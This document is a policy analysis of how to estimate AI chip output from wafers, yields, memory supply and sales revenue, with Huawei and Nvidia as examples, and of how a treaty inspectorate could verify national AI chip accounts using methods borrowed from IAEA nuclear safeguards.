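$$N = \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

where $d$ is the wafer's diameter and $A$ is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second allows for the incomplete dies around the rim, and equals the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die. For a die of 600 square millimetres on a 300-millimetre wafer, the terms are 118 and 27, which leaves about 90 dies. The exact number depends on the die's shape and the width of the saw cuts, and a fab can read it off its own layout.

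Yield is harder to know. The simplest model assumes that defects fall at random and that a single one ruins a die:

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

Here $D$ is the number of defects per unit of area. Because the area is in the exponent, large dies have much lower yields than small ones. Epoch AI gives an example based on Huawei's Kirin 9020, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies made on the same process would work.

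Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of only about 400 square millimetres each and is rated for less computing power. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the change. At the defect rate in the Kirin example, a wafer would carry 80 of the larger dies, of which 14 would work, enough for 7 chips. It would carry 143 of the smaller dies, of which 50 would work, enough for 25 chips. A 910C is worth about 0.8 H100-equivalents and a 950 about 0.5, so the 950 would give more than twice as much computing power per wafer.

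The 70 percent figure is an assumption. The model is also too pessimistic for AI chips, because designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. Nvidia sells its main version of the H100 with 132 of the die's 144 processor blocks turned on. Yield also tends to rise as engineers gain experience with a process, so last year's figure could understate this year's output. An inspectorate would need the fab's test results for each batch and the rule for deciding which partly faulty dies count as good.

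It would also need order records showing which wafers carry AI dies. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former US official Chris McGuire says that Huawei makes more than 50 million smartphone chips a year. If they were all the size of the Kirin 9020 and 70 percent of dies worked, making them would take about 13,000 wafers a month. Those wafers could instead carry the logic for about a million 910Cs a year, even at the low yield above.

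### From good dies to finished chips

A finished AI chip needs several parts at once, so the scarcest part limits output:

$$\text{chips} = y_p \times \min\left(\frac{W N Y}{k},\ \frac{M}{m},\ P\right)$$

In this formula, $W$ is the number of AI wafers a year, $k$ the number of logic dies in each chip, $M$ the supply of memory stacks, $m$ the number of stacks in each chip, and $P$ the number of packages the packaging plants can start. The packaging yield, $y_p$, comes last because a failed package can ruin the good dies and memory inside it. Multiplying the result by the H100-equivalents per chip gives computing power.

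State A is an invented country, and the numbers are illustrative. Its own firms run 4,000 AI wafers a month, and each wafer has 90 gross dies. Each chip needs two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the country has 5 million stacks available for the year. Its packaging plants have spare capacity, and 90 percent of their packages work.

| State A, one year | 40% die yield | 20% die yield |
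|---|---|---|
| AI wafers | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| Gross dies | 4,320,000 | 4,320,000 |
| Good dies | 1,728,000 | 864,000 |
| Chips for which there are enough dies | 864,000 | 432,000 |
| Chips for which there is enough memory | 625,000 | 625,000 |
| Working chips after packaging | 562,500 | 388,800 |
| H100-equivalents, at 0.8 per chip | 450,000 | 311,040 |

Memory limits State A's chip output when its yield is above about 29 percent, and the number of working dies limits it at lower yields. If inspectors know that State A has only 5 million memory stacks and that its yield is above this threshold, they can calculate its output without knowing the exact yield. Below the threshold, each percentage point of yield changes the output.

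In the first column, State A also has 478,000 good dies that it can't use for lack of memory. With 1.9 million more memory stacks, bought or smuggled, it could turn them into another 215,100 working chips, or about 172,000 H100-equivalents. That would raise its output from 450,000 to 622,000 H100-equivalents, above a cap of 500,000, without any extra wafers. A declaration therefore needs to include unpackaged dies and loose memory stacks as well as finished chips.

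### Which parts were scarce in 2025

In 2025 the world's AI chip makers were in much the same position as State A. Venkat Somala found in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in March 2026 that advanced packaging and memory, rather than logic dies, had limited production. The four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's HBM by value and more than 90 percent of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method for AI chips. They used only about 12 percent of the most advanced logic wafers, those made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes.

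To get these shares, Epoch AI estimated how many chips each designer sold, then worked backwards to the parts in those chips using die sizes, yields and memory per chip. It compared the result with total supply, which it put at 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers, about 600,000 packaging wafers and $31.6 billion of HBM. It also allowed for the time between production steps, since a chip shipped in March may contain a die from November.

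The evidence of tight supply is stronger for packaging than for memory. Epoch AI measured packaging use as a share of plant capacity, so a share above 90 percent means that the plants were nearly full. It measured HBM use as a share of total HBM sales. AI chips are almost the only product that uses HBM, so their share of sales would be close to 100 percent whether HBM was scarce or plentiful. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that HBM was in short supply in 2025, but the 90 percent figure alone cannot establish that.

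Only 12 percent of advanced logic wafers carried AI dies. In a later article, Epoch AI points out that phones, PCs and networking equipment kept the advanced fabs busy, so AI designers could get more wafers only by outbidding other customers. A government could order fabs to give AI chips a larger share. An upper limit that assumed every advanced wafer carried AI dies would be about eight times too high. Packaging capacity gives a much closer limit, but it soon goes out of date. CoWoS capacity grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later.

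### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Huawei's output is the most disputed number in this field, and estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about dies and memory. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, put the figure at 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs and the rest the older 910B, which has a single logic die. Epoch AI lists other estimates in between, including 700,000 from the brokerage Bernstein and about 300,000 910Cs from a Bloomberg report. Epoch AI chose 800,000 for its own estimate, largely because SemiAnalysis's was the most detailed, so the two figures are not independent.

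In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire uses 400,000 as his main case and treats 800,000 as very aggressive. He cites SemiAnalysis for a figure of only 200,000 to 300,000 in 2025, but SemiAnalysis's article forecasts a number of that size for 2026.

The origin of the logic dies may explain the gap between the lowest and highest figures. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 2.9 million TSMC dies reached Huawei. By its estimates, the Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025 required about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed, so TSMC dies could have supplied all of them even if SMIC had made none. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce figure may cover only chips made entirely in China, in which case 200,000 and 805,000 could both be right. This explanation remains a guess, because McGuire and Epoch AI both quote the government's number without any yield or wafer count behind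 it.

In October 2024, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis thought the supply of dies from TSMC was small compared with what SMIC was making for Huawei, but a year later they wrote that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. McGuire goes further and raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of the 910-series dies.

SMIC has enough capacity to make either 200,000 or 800,000 910Cs, so its capacity does not show which figure is right. Patel and colleagues estimate this capacity at 45,000 wafers a month on 7-nanometre and finer processes at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. With 14 good dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 80 percent, 200,000 910Cs would take about 2,900 wafers a month and 800,000 would take about 11,700.

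Estimates of chip output vary widely with the assumed yields and wafer allocation. In his ChinaTalk interview, McGuire's generous case for Huawei assumed a die yield of 30 percent, a packaging yield of 75 percent and half of the wafers going to AI chips. His harsher case assumed 10, 50 and 25 percent. The generous case gives nine times as many AI chips per wafer as the harsher one. SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that SMIC could make millions of Ascends even at a yield of 20 percent, which is possible if SMIC devotes most of its advanced wafers to them. His firm's claim that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month" is too high, at least for the 910C, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of that size before any losses. The firm may have meant millions a year.

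Memory explains most of the disagreement about 2026. According to Patel and colleagues, China had acquired 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each, and would run out of them by the end of 2025. CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They concluded that Huawei's output would fall.

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI, is 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. It adds up four groups of chips:

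| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably similar to a phone's | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half of these chips contain no HBM. Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models, but Huawei designed the 950PR for processing a user's prompt before the model starts to answer, the part of the work that needs memory speed least. In this estimate, an agreement that defined AI chips by their HBM would miss 750,000 chips, which provide about 43 percent of the computing power.

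The two forecasts give similar numbers of chips with Chinese HBM, but for different chips. Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000 is for the 950DT, which needs four stacks of HBM, while SemiAnalysis's forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 is for the 910C, which needs eight. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips would therefore contain about a million stacks, half as many as SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make.

Epoch AI's estimate for the leftover stockpile is sensitive to small changes in its assumptions. It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and had used 7.6 million of them by the end of 2025, including those lost in failed packages. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, the remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 910Cs. At a yield of 90 percent, the same method would give about 410,000, because Huawei would have used fewer stacks already and would waste fewer of the rest.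 Another 150,000 chips in the 910C total depend on smuggled memory, which Epoch AI inferred from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls highly speculative.

Timing matters even more for Chinese HBM. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI does not apply the year-end rate to the whole year, and it allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. Together, these choices cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

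The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips, which matches Epoch AI's total. But both this figure and the 750,000 for the 950PR come from press reports of what Huawei expects or plans, so neither is evidence of what the plants have made.

The packaging plants' test records would show whether Huawei finished closer to 200,000 or 800,000 chips in 2025, but they might not show how many contained only Chinese-made dies. Inspectors could estimate that share by opening a random sample of chips and identifying who made the dies. A teardown has found TSMC logic and Korean memory in the 910C, but examining a few chips can't establish how common those parts are. If a quarter of 400 randomly chosen chips had SMIC dies, the true share would probably lie between 21 and 29 percent.

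The most useful observation for 2026 would have been a count of the foreign HBM stacks in stock on 1 January. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected almost none, while Epoch AI's estimate implies about 4.3 million. Huawei has probably used most of them by now, but the dates on which its chips were packaged could still help distinguish between these estimates. If several hundred thousand 910Cs were packaged in 2026, either the stockpile lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected or smugglers brought in more stacks.

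### Counting chips from sales revenue

Analysts can skip the wafers altogether if they know how much money a designer earned from its chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, uses this method for Nvidia and AMD:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{R \times s}{p}$$

$R$ is the designer's revenue from AI computing hardware, $s$ is the share of that revenue from a particular chip, and $p$ is the chip's average price. Nvidia publishes $R$ every quarter and gives hints about $s$. Epoch AI takes $p$ from press reports and analysts.

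Nvidia has given outsiders one good chance to check their estimates of chip numbers. Figures from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, imply that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total of 6.84 million is about 2 percent below Nvidia's 7 million, but its Blackwell estimate is 15 percent too low. Because a Blackwell chip has much more computing power than a Hopper, the error in total computing power is larger than the error in the number of chips. Huang gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million because he was counting dies, and each chip has two. A treaty that did not define "chip" would invite the same confusion.

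The weak point in estimating chip numbers from revenue is the price per chip. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper chips. That is about 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at $25,000, the average price implied by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's figures.

Estimating chip output from wafers replaces uncertainty about price with uncertainty about yield. Suppose that Nvidia's Blackwell dies took up 150,000 wafers, with 60 gross dies on each wafer and two dies in each chip. If two thirds of the dies worked, they would make 3 million chips, ignoring losses in packaging. If 60 percent worked, they would make 2.7 million. These wafer and yield numbers are invented, but they show that a modest error in yield can matter about as much as a modest error in price.

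The two methods also count chips at different times. Revenue covers the chips that Nvidia has sold, while wafer counts also include dies still in production and finished chips in storage. Epoch AI assumes that a fab completes a logic wafer about ten weeks before Nvidia sells the finished chip. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory at cost, including $8.8 billion of finished goods. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s on hand at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers. A count based on sales would omit those H200s, which alone exceed a production cap of 500,000 H100-equivalents.

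The wafer figures are not an entirely separate check, because outsiders usually calculate them from revenue too. Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an assumed price per wafer. Its quarterly estimates of 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 were 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's. Those wafers carry many companies' products, so the comparison tests the wafer count, not the number of Nvidia chips. Plant records would give an inspectorate a wafer count that does not depend on prices.

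For other companies the errors can be much larger. Working mainly from data centres, Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Amazon then announced that the number was 1.4 million. Even in the current database, most 90 percent ranges run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

The revenue method does not work for Huawei, which is not listed on a stock exchange and does not report its AI chip sales separately. Cambricon is listed in Shanghai, and it reported in its 2025 annual report that it produced 127,673 units and sold 117,436. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,200 simple chips for small devices and arrived at 110,232 AI chips sold. Cambricon has already published much of the information a treaty would require, because its shareholders are entitled to it.

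### What H100-equivalents leave out

The last step in the conversion depends on the choice of measure. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. An 8-bit operation uses numbers that are eight binary digits long. Shorter formats are faster but less precise. The 8-bit format is now common both for running AI models and for training them at the major laboratories.

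The number format usually makes little difference when comparing chips, because most chips double in speed when the number of bits is halved. But the H100 is no faster at 4 bits than at 8. The Ascend 950 can do 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which makes it worth half an H100, and 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations, which makes the two chips about equal on paper for work that needs only 4-bit precision. The 910C does not support the 8-bit format that Epoch AI used for its Huawei forecast, so Epoch AI compared it with the H100 at 16 bits instead and estimated that it was worth about 0.8 of an H100.

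Published specifications can also conflict. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 counts as 0.26 H100-equivalents by its reported 8-bit speed and 0.35 by its reported 16-bit speed. The 110,232 chips that Cambricon sold in 2025 would therefore count as about 29,000 or 38,000 H100-equivalents.

Memory speed can matter more than computing speed. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and often waits for them. Nvidia's H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's computing speed but can read its memory about 20 percent faster. The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same logic and count equally as H100-equivalents, yet the 950DT reads memory two and a half times as fast as the 950PR. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 measured by computing speed, or 2.8 million measured by memory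 speed.

Interconnect, the wiring that lets chips exchange data, is even harder to put into a single number. In a large training run, chips sit idle while they wait for data from each other. Nvidia links 72 Blackwell chips so that any of them can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips, but distant chips in them have to share connections, and Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows them down. The amount of training that a given set of chips can do therefore depends on how the buyer connects them, which the plant's operator may not know.

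Software lowers actual performance further. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, compared with 80 percent on paper. The parties would do better to base a cap on performance on paper, because software improves over time and a state should not be able to declare less capacity by running its chips badly.

The number of chips that MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep unmonitored depends on how performance is measured. The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents allows 106 H20s measured by 8-bit speed, but only 13 measured by memory speed. If states declare how many chips of each model they have, and the agreement lists a conversion rate for each model, the parties can change the rates later without recounting the chips.

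## Drawing up a national chip account and checking that it balances

A national chip account starts with the AI chips a state held at the beginning of a period, adds those it made and imported, and subtracts those it exported and retired. The result is the book stock, the number of chips the state should hold at the end of the period. Inspectors then count the chips, and the difference between the book stock and their count is the residual. Nuclear inspectors have kept similar accounts for uranium and plutonium for half a century, so the method's weaknesses are well known.

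### What a state would declare

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a hypothetical treaty under which states report the existence, location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and of the machines that make such chips. A list like that covers the stock. To test a production figure as well, inspectors need to know how many wafers, dies and packages lie behind it, with a separate line for each site and chip type. In State A, the invented country whose own firms run 48,000 AI wafers a year, three lines of the declaration might look like this:

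| Field | Domestic fab | Domestic packaging plant | Foreign-owned fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Address and coordinates | Address and coordinates | Address and coordinates |
| Host state | State A | State A | State A |
| Ultimate parent | Company in State A | Company in State A | Company in State B |
| Designer | Company in State A | Company in State A | Company in State C |
| Chip type | Model 1 (two dies, eight memory stacks) | Model 1 | Model 2 (two dies) |
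| Wafers started | 48,000 | None | 12,000 |
| Good dies | 1,728,000 made | 1,250,000 received and used | 432,000 made |
| Packages | None | 625,000 started, 562,500 working | None |
| Serial numbers | One per wafer | One per working chip | One per wafer |
| Destination | 1,250,000 dies to the packaging plant, 478,000 in store | Data centres and dealers, by name | Packaging plant in State C |

Most of these entries can be checked against another line. The domestic fab ships 1,250,000 dies to the packaging plant, so the plant should report receiving the same number. At two dies per chip, that is enough for the 625,000 packages the plant started. The chip type determines how many parts each chip has and its conversion rate to H100-equivalents.

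A detailed declaration is riskier to falsify. A government that reports only a national total has to invent just one number, but if it reports every site, a visit to a single plant can prove the declaration false. Baker adds that deceptive states sometimes contradict themselves by accident. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the intended use as acid filtration.

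A chip treaty could copy its reporting calendar from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), the model for the agency's agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state sends its first report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. It then reports changes within 30 days of the end of each month and a full balance within 30 days of each physical inventory. The opening inventory covers all safeguarded material in the state, "irrespective of its origin". Under the same wording, a state would list a smuggled H100 like any other chip and would not have to explain how it arrived.

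States use the IAEA's reporting form to record the shipper, the receiver, the point of measurement and the type of change. Any correction must identify the entry it corrects, so a state cannot change earlier figures without leaving a record.

Fab owners will object to declaring both how many wafers they start and how many good dies they produce, because anyone who knows the number of dies on a wafer can work out the yield, which is a trade secret. Nuclear agreements let a state ask for a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure only what enters and leaves it. The same arrangement would protect a fab's process recipes but not its yield, since yield is the ratio of what leaves to what enters. The inspectorate would have to see both figures and keep them from the other parties. The IAEA's model agreement already requires the agency to protect commercial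 secrets in this way.

The parties also have to decide where the account begins. Nuclear accounting leaves out uranium ore and applies in full only once the material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Blank wafers are like ore, because any chipmaker can buy them and most will never carry an AI chip. The account could begin when a fab prints the first layer of an AI design on a wafer.

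### Matching the host's report with the owner's

Both states would declare the foreign-owned fab, State A because it hosts the plant and State B because the parent company is based there. State A has the customs papers for exported dies and can send officials to the plant. State B can examine the parent's accounts, the orders from designers and the yield data that the fab sends to headquarters. To understate the fab's output, State A would need help from State B or the company.

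Matching reports from the two governments are weak evidence if both copied the figure from the fab's manager, who could have told both the same lie. The treaty should therefore require each government to work from its own records. Comparing reports is also less useful when the two states are allies that both want to hide production. It fails when the owner has lost access to the plant, as Nexperia's Chinese owner did in Europe, and inspectors should then treat the missing report as a reason to visit.

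To avoid double counting, the inspectorate adds up only the hosts' figures and uses the owners' figures as a check. If $H_f$ is the host's figure for fab $f$ and $W_f$ the owner's, then

$$\text{world total} = \sum_f H_f \quad \text{and} \quad d_f = H_f - W_f$$

where $d_f$ is the discrepancy that the inspectorate has to investigate. If State B reported 418,000 dies instead of 432,000, the discrepancy would be 14,000, or about twelve days' output. The parent might simply close its books on 19 December, or it might use a stricter definition of a good die. If neither explanation holds, inspectors can ask for the fab's test records.

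The IAEA runs a similar check on shipments, which it calls transit matching. According to its safeguards glossary, the agency compares each reported shipment with the receiver's report, sends states the results twice a year and asks for more information when it needs it.

The choice between location and ownership changes State A's die production considerably:

| Good dies in one year | Location rule | Ownership rule |
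|---|---|---|
| State A's own fabs | 1,728,000 | 1,728,000 |
| Foreign-owned fab in State A | 432,000 | 0 |
| **State A's total** | **2,160,000** | **1,728,000** |
| Added to State B's total | 0 | 432,000 |

State A's total is 25 percent higher under the location rule. If the treaty capped die production at 2 million a year, the same fab output would put State A over the cap under the location rule but not under the other rule.

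State A's production of finished chips is 562,500 under both rules, because the foreign-owned fab's 432,000 dies go abroad for packaging. At two dies per chip and a packaging yield of 90 percent, those dies become 194,400 chips, which count as State C's production. Any that State A buys back enter its chip account as imports. In State A's ledger for dies, the 432,000 appear once as production and once as exports, so they add nothing to its stock of loose dies.

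### State A's balance for the year

State A began the year with 1,200,000 chips. It made 562,500, imported 150,000, exported 50,000 and retired 90,000. The book stock $B$ and the residual $R$ are

$$B = S_0 + P + M - X - D$$

$$R = B - S_1$$

where $S_0$ is the opening stock, $P$ production, $M$ imports, $X$ exports, $D$ retirements and $S_1$ the inspectors' closing count. The book stock comes to 1,772,500. Inspectors count 1,735,000 chips, which leaves a residual of 37,500.

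The residual is positive when inspectors find fewer chips than the records imply, and negative when they find more. A negative residual could point to smuggled imports or undeclared production.

Some of the shortfall may be chips in transit. If exported chips stayed on the sender's account until the receiving state took responsibility for them, as nuclear material does, State A's account would still include chips at sea, which inspectors in State A could not find. If 12,000 chips were at sea on the day of the count, 25,500 of the missing chips would remain unexplained. The account therefore needs a line for chips in transit.

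The account for loose dies deserves as much attention as the one for chips. With enough memory, State A could make 215,100 working chips from its 478,000 spare dies, nearly six times the residual.

### Testing the residual

Every figure in the account is a little wrong. Inspectors miss chips or count them twice, and owners scrap broken chips without reporting them. To judge whether 37,500 is a large gap, an inspectorate needs to estimate the likely error in each line. Suppose that one standard deviation is 1 percent for each stock count, 2 percent for production, 5 percent for imports and exports, and 10 percent for retirements:

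| Line | Chips | Error | Error in chips | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,200,000 | 1% | 12,000 | 20% |
| Production | 562,500 | 2% | 11,250 | 18% |
| Imports | 150,000 | 5% | 7,500 | 8% |
| Exports | 50,000 | 5% | 2,500 | 1% |
| Retirements | 90,000 | 10% | 9,000 | 11% |
| Closing count | 1,735,000 | 1% | 17,350 | 42% |

If the errors are independent of each other, the standard deviation of the residual is the square root of the sum of their squares:

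$$\sigma_R = \sqrt{12{,}000^2 + 11{,}250^2 + 7{,}500^2 + 2{,}500^2 + 9{,}000^2 + 17{,}350^2} \approx 26{,}700$$

The residual is 1.4 times this figure. If the errors are normally distributed, an honest state would show a shortfall at least this large about one year in twelve. Within two standard deviations, the number of chips actually missing could be from zero to about 91,000. The test therefore does not show whether State A is honest, and an inspectorate that accused it on this evidence would often be wrong.

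The account also doesn't show that all the chips are there. At 0.8 H100-equivalents each, 37,500 chips have the computing power of 30,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, they could perform $10^{24}$ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 23 hours, and about $9 \times 10^{25}$ in ninety days. The ninety-day total is several times the usual outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

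The inspectorate has to choose how large a residual will trigger an investigation. If it accepts a false alarm in 5 percent of honest years, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 44,000 chips, and State A passes. But a state that had hidden 37,500 chips would also pass about six times in ten. The chance of detection reaches 95 percent only when a state hides about 88,000 chips. A lower threshold would catch more cheating but also trigger more investigations of honest states.

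Better data would help more than a different threshold, provided that the inspectorate improves the lines that contribute most to the variance. The two stock counts contribute 62 percent and exports 1 percent, so perfect export records would hardly change the result. If the inspectorate could cut every error to a tenth of its current size, a residual of 37,500 would be 14 standard deviations, and measurement error could no longer explain it.

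The calculation also assumes that errors in the two stock counts are unrelated. If inspectors overlook the same kind of server room every year and miss 1 percent of the chips each time, the two errors largely cancel. The account then appears to balance even though about 17,000 chips are never counted.

### How nuclear inspectors treat missing material

Nuclear accounting uses the same equation. The IAEA calls the residual "material unaccounted for" and calculates it separately for each material balance area, a part of a plant or a site where operators can measure everything that enters, leaves and remains. Inspectors compare the result with its expected error, as in State A's case. They must also report the amount unaccounted for with its limits of accuracy, so a reader can see how much material could be missing without being detected.

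Even good nuclear plants have accounting errors large enough to matter. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of 0.2 percent when an enrichment plant closes its material balance, 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 percent for waste stores. State A's error is about 1.5 percent of its book stock, so its chip account is less exact than a reprocessing plant's account.

The agency judges missing material by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, the annual balance would have an expected error of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. It could not reliably detect the loss of enough plutonium for one bomb, or even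 for several.

In 2003 Japan disclosed that its older reprocessing plant at Tokai had accumulated a shortfall of 206 kilograms of plutonium since 1977, more than 25 significant quantities. Officials attributed most of it to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much plutonium had come in. No evidence of diversion emerged, but the shortfall had built up over a quarter of a century before it became public.

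One way inspectors can strengthen a weak test is to add up the residuals over several years. Each year's closing count is also the next year's opening count, so if inspectors overlook 37,500 chips one year and find them the next, the first residual is too high by 37,500 and the second is too low by the same amount. These errors cancel in the total, while chips that are really gone still count as missing.

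Suppose State A's production, trade and retirements were the same for four years and 37,500 chips disappeared each year. If the errors in those three figures were independent from year to year, the cumulative shortfall of 150,000 chips would have a standard deviation of about 48,400. The shortfall would then be 3.1 standard deviations, which is hard to dismiss. If the errors went the same way every year, for example because a fab always overstated its yield, the standard deviation would be about 74,700 and the shortfall only 2.0 standard deviations. Either way, the hidden chips could have been running for up to four years.

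Dividing the country into smaller accounts helps inspectors detect a loss sooner. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and almost no deliveries or removals. If inspectors count the chips twice, with an error of 1 percent each time, the difference between the counts has a standard deviation of about 1,400 chips. A loss of 5,000 chips would be 3.5 standard deviations, compared with less than a fifth of a standard deviation in the national account. But more accounts produce more false alarms. With fifty sites and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, inspectors should expect two or three sites with no missing chips to fail each year.

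None of these methods works if a state falsifies the entries. State A could declare that it had retired 90,000 chips, destroy only 60,000 and hide the rest. The book stock and the count would both be 30,000 lower than if it had been honest, so the residual would not change. The IAEA lists overstated discards and understated production among the standard ways to conceal a diversion. Under its model agreement, safeguards on material that stays in the state end only when the material has been used up, has been diluted beyond use or has become "practicably irrecoverable". Since a chip that is switched off and stored can be used again, the equivalent rule would keep a retired chip on the account until an inspector has seen it destroyed.

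Nuclear accountancy has a good record at the sites it covers. Baker found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq planned to do so after invading Kuwait but did not carry out the plan. The accounts may have deterred such attempts, but another explanation is that states preferred to build secret facilities. Iraq's main effort used undeclared plants, where accountancy cannot detect losses because there are no accounts to check.

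### Wafers as bulk material, chips as items

The IAEA treats powder, liquid and gas as bulk material, which operators have to weigh and sample. These measurements always contain some error, so accounts of bulk material are not expected to balance exactly. For items that inspectors can count and identify individually, such as fuel assemblies in a reactor's storage pond, the IAEA says the difference between the records and the count should be zero, so even one missing item has to be investigated.

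For accounting purposes, an AI chip starts production as bulk material and becomes an item at the packaging plant. Fabs number their wafers, but an uncertain share of the dies on each one will work, so good dies behave like bulk material. A 2 percent error in State A's figure of 1,728,000 dies is about 35,000 dies, enough for more than 15,000 working chips. A nuclear fuel fabrication plant also handles both bulk material and items, since it takes in uranium powder and produces numbered fuel assemblies.

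According to an early proposal for a chip registry, published in the magazine Asterisk, manufacturers already tag advanced chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove. The registry would record each change of owner and track damaged and retired chips.

With a list of serial numbers, inspectors would not need the statistical test for finished chips. They could compare the 1,772,500 numbers that should be in State A with those they find. This produces two lists, one of missing chips and one of chips that nobody declared. The residual is only the difference between them:

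$$R = \text{missing chips} - \text{undeclared chips}$$

A residual of 37,500 could mean that 37,500 chips are missing and none are undeclared, or that 60,000 are missing and inspectors have found 22,500 undeclared chips, which would be far more serious. Inspectors cannot distinguish between these cases from a national total, so they need to check serial numbers. This also lets them detect when a state moves a chip between data centres to have it counted twice.

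The account records who last held each missing chip and where it was going, so inspectors know which owner to ask about it. Suppose they establish that 12,000 of the missing chips were at sea and that repair shops had scrapped another 8,000 without reporting it. They would still have a list of 17,500 chips to find. If most of those had gone to the same dealer, inspectors would know to start there, which they could not have learned from a residual of 1.4 standard deviations.

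A state could put a copied serial number on a cheap chip and hide the real chip, much as the IAEA worries about dummy fuel assemblies. A large diversion could also look like many small, legal sales, unless sellers report each transfer to an owner small enough to be exempt from monitoring. Under MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, 37,500 of State A's chips would fill 1,875 unmonitored collections. Nuclear accounts have separate codes for exempting material and for bringing it back under safeguards, and a chip account could use similar codes.

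### How many chips would be a significant quantity

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only large-scale computing, which it defines as the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months. This definition sets the scope of verification, not the number of missing chips that should cause alarm, but it suggests a significant quantity in the thousands as a rough starting point.

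A more exact number depends on what the treaty prohibits and how long hidden chips could run before anyone noticed. Rearranging the formula for training time gives the number of chips that a prohibited run of $C$ operations needs:

$$N = \frac{C}{p \times u \times T}$$

Here $p$ and $u$ are again a chip's peak speed and the share of it that the run achieves, and $T$ is the time between the chips' disappearance and their discovery. For H100s at 40 percent use, the results in H100-equivalents are:

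| Time before discovery | Limit of $10^{24}$ operations | Limit of $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 960 | 96,000 |
| 90 days | 320 | 32,000 |
| One year | 79 | 7,900 |

State A's missing 30,000 H100-equivalents would be more than 90 significant quantities under the stricter limit with a count every 90 days, but slightly less than one under the looser limit. The same residual could therefore be an emergency under one treaty and tolerable under another.

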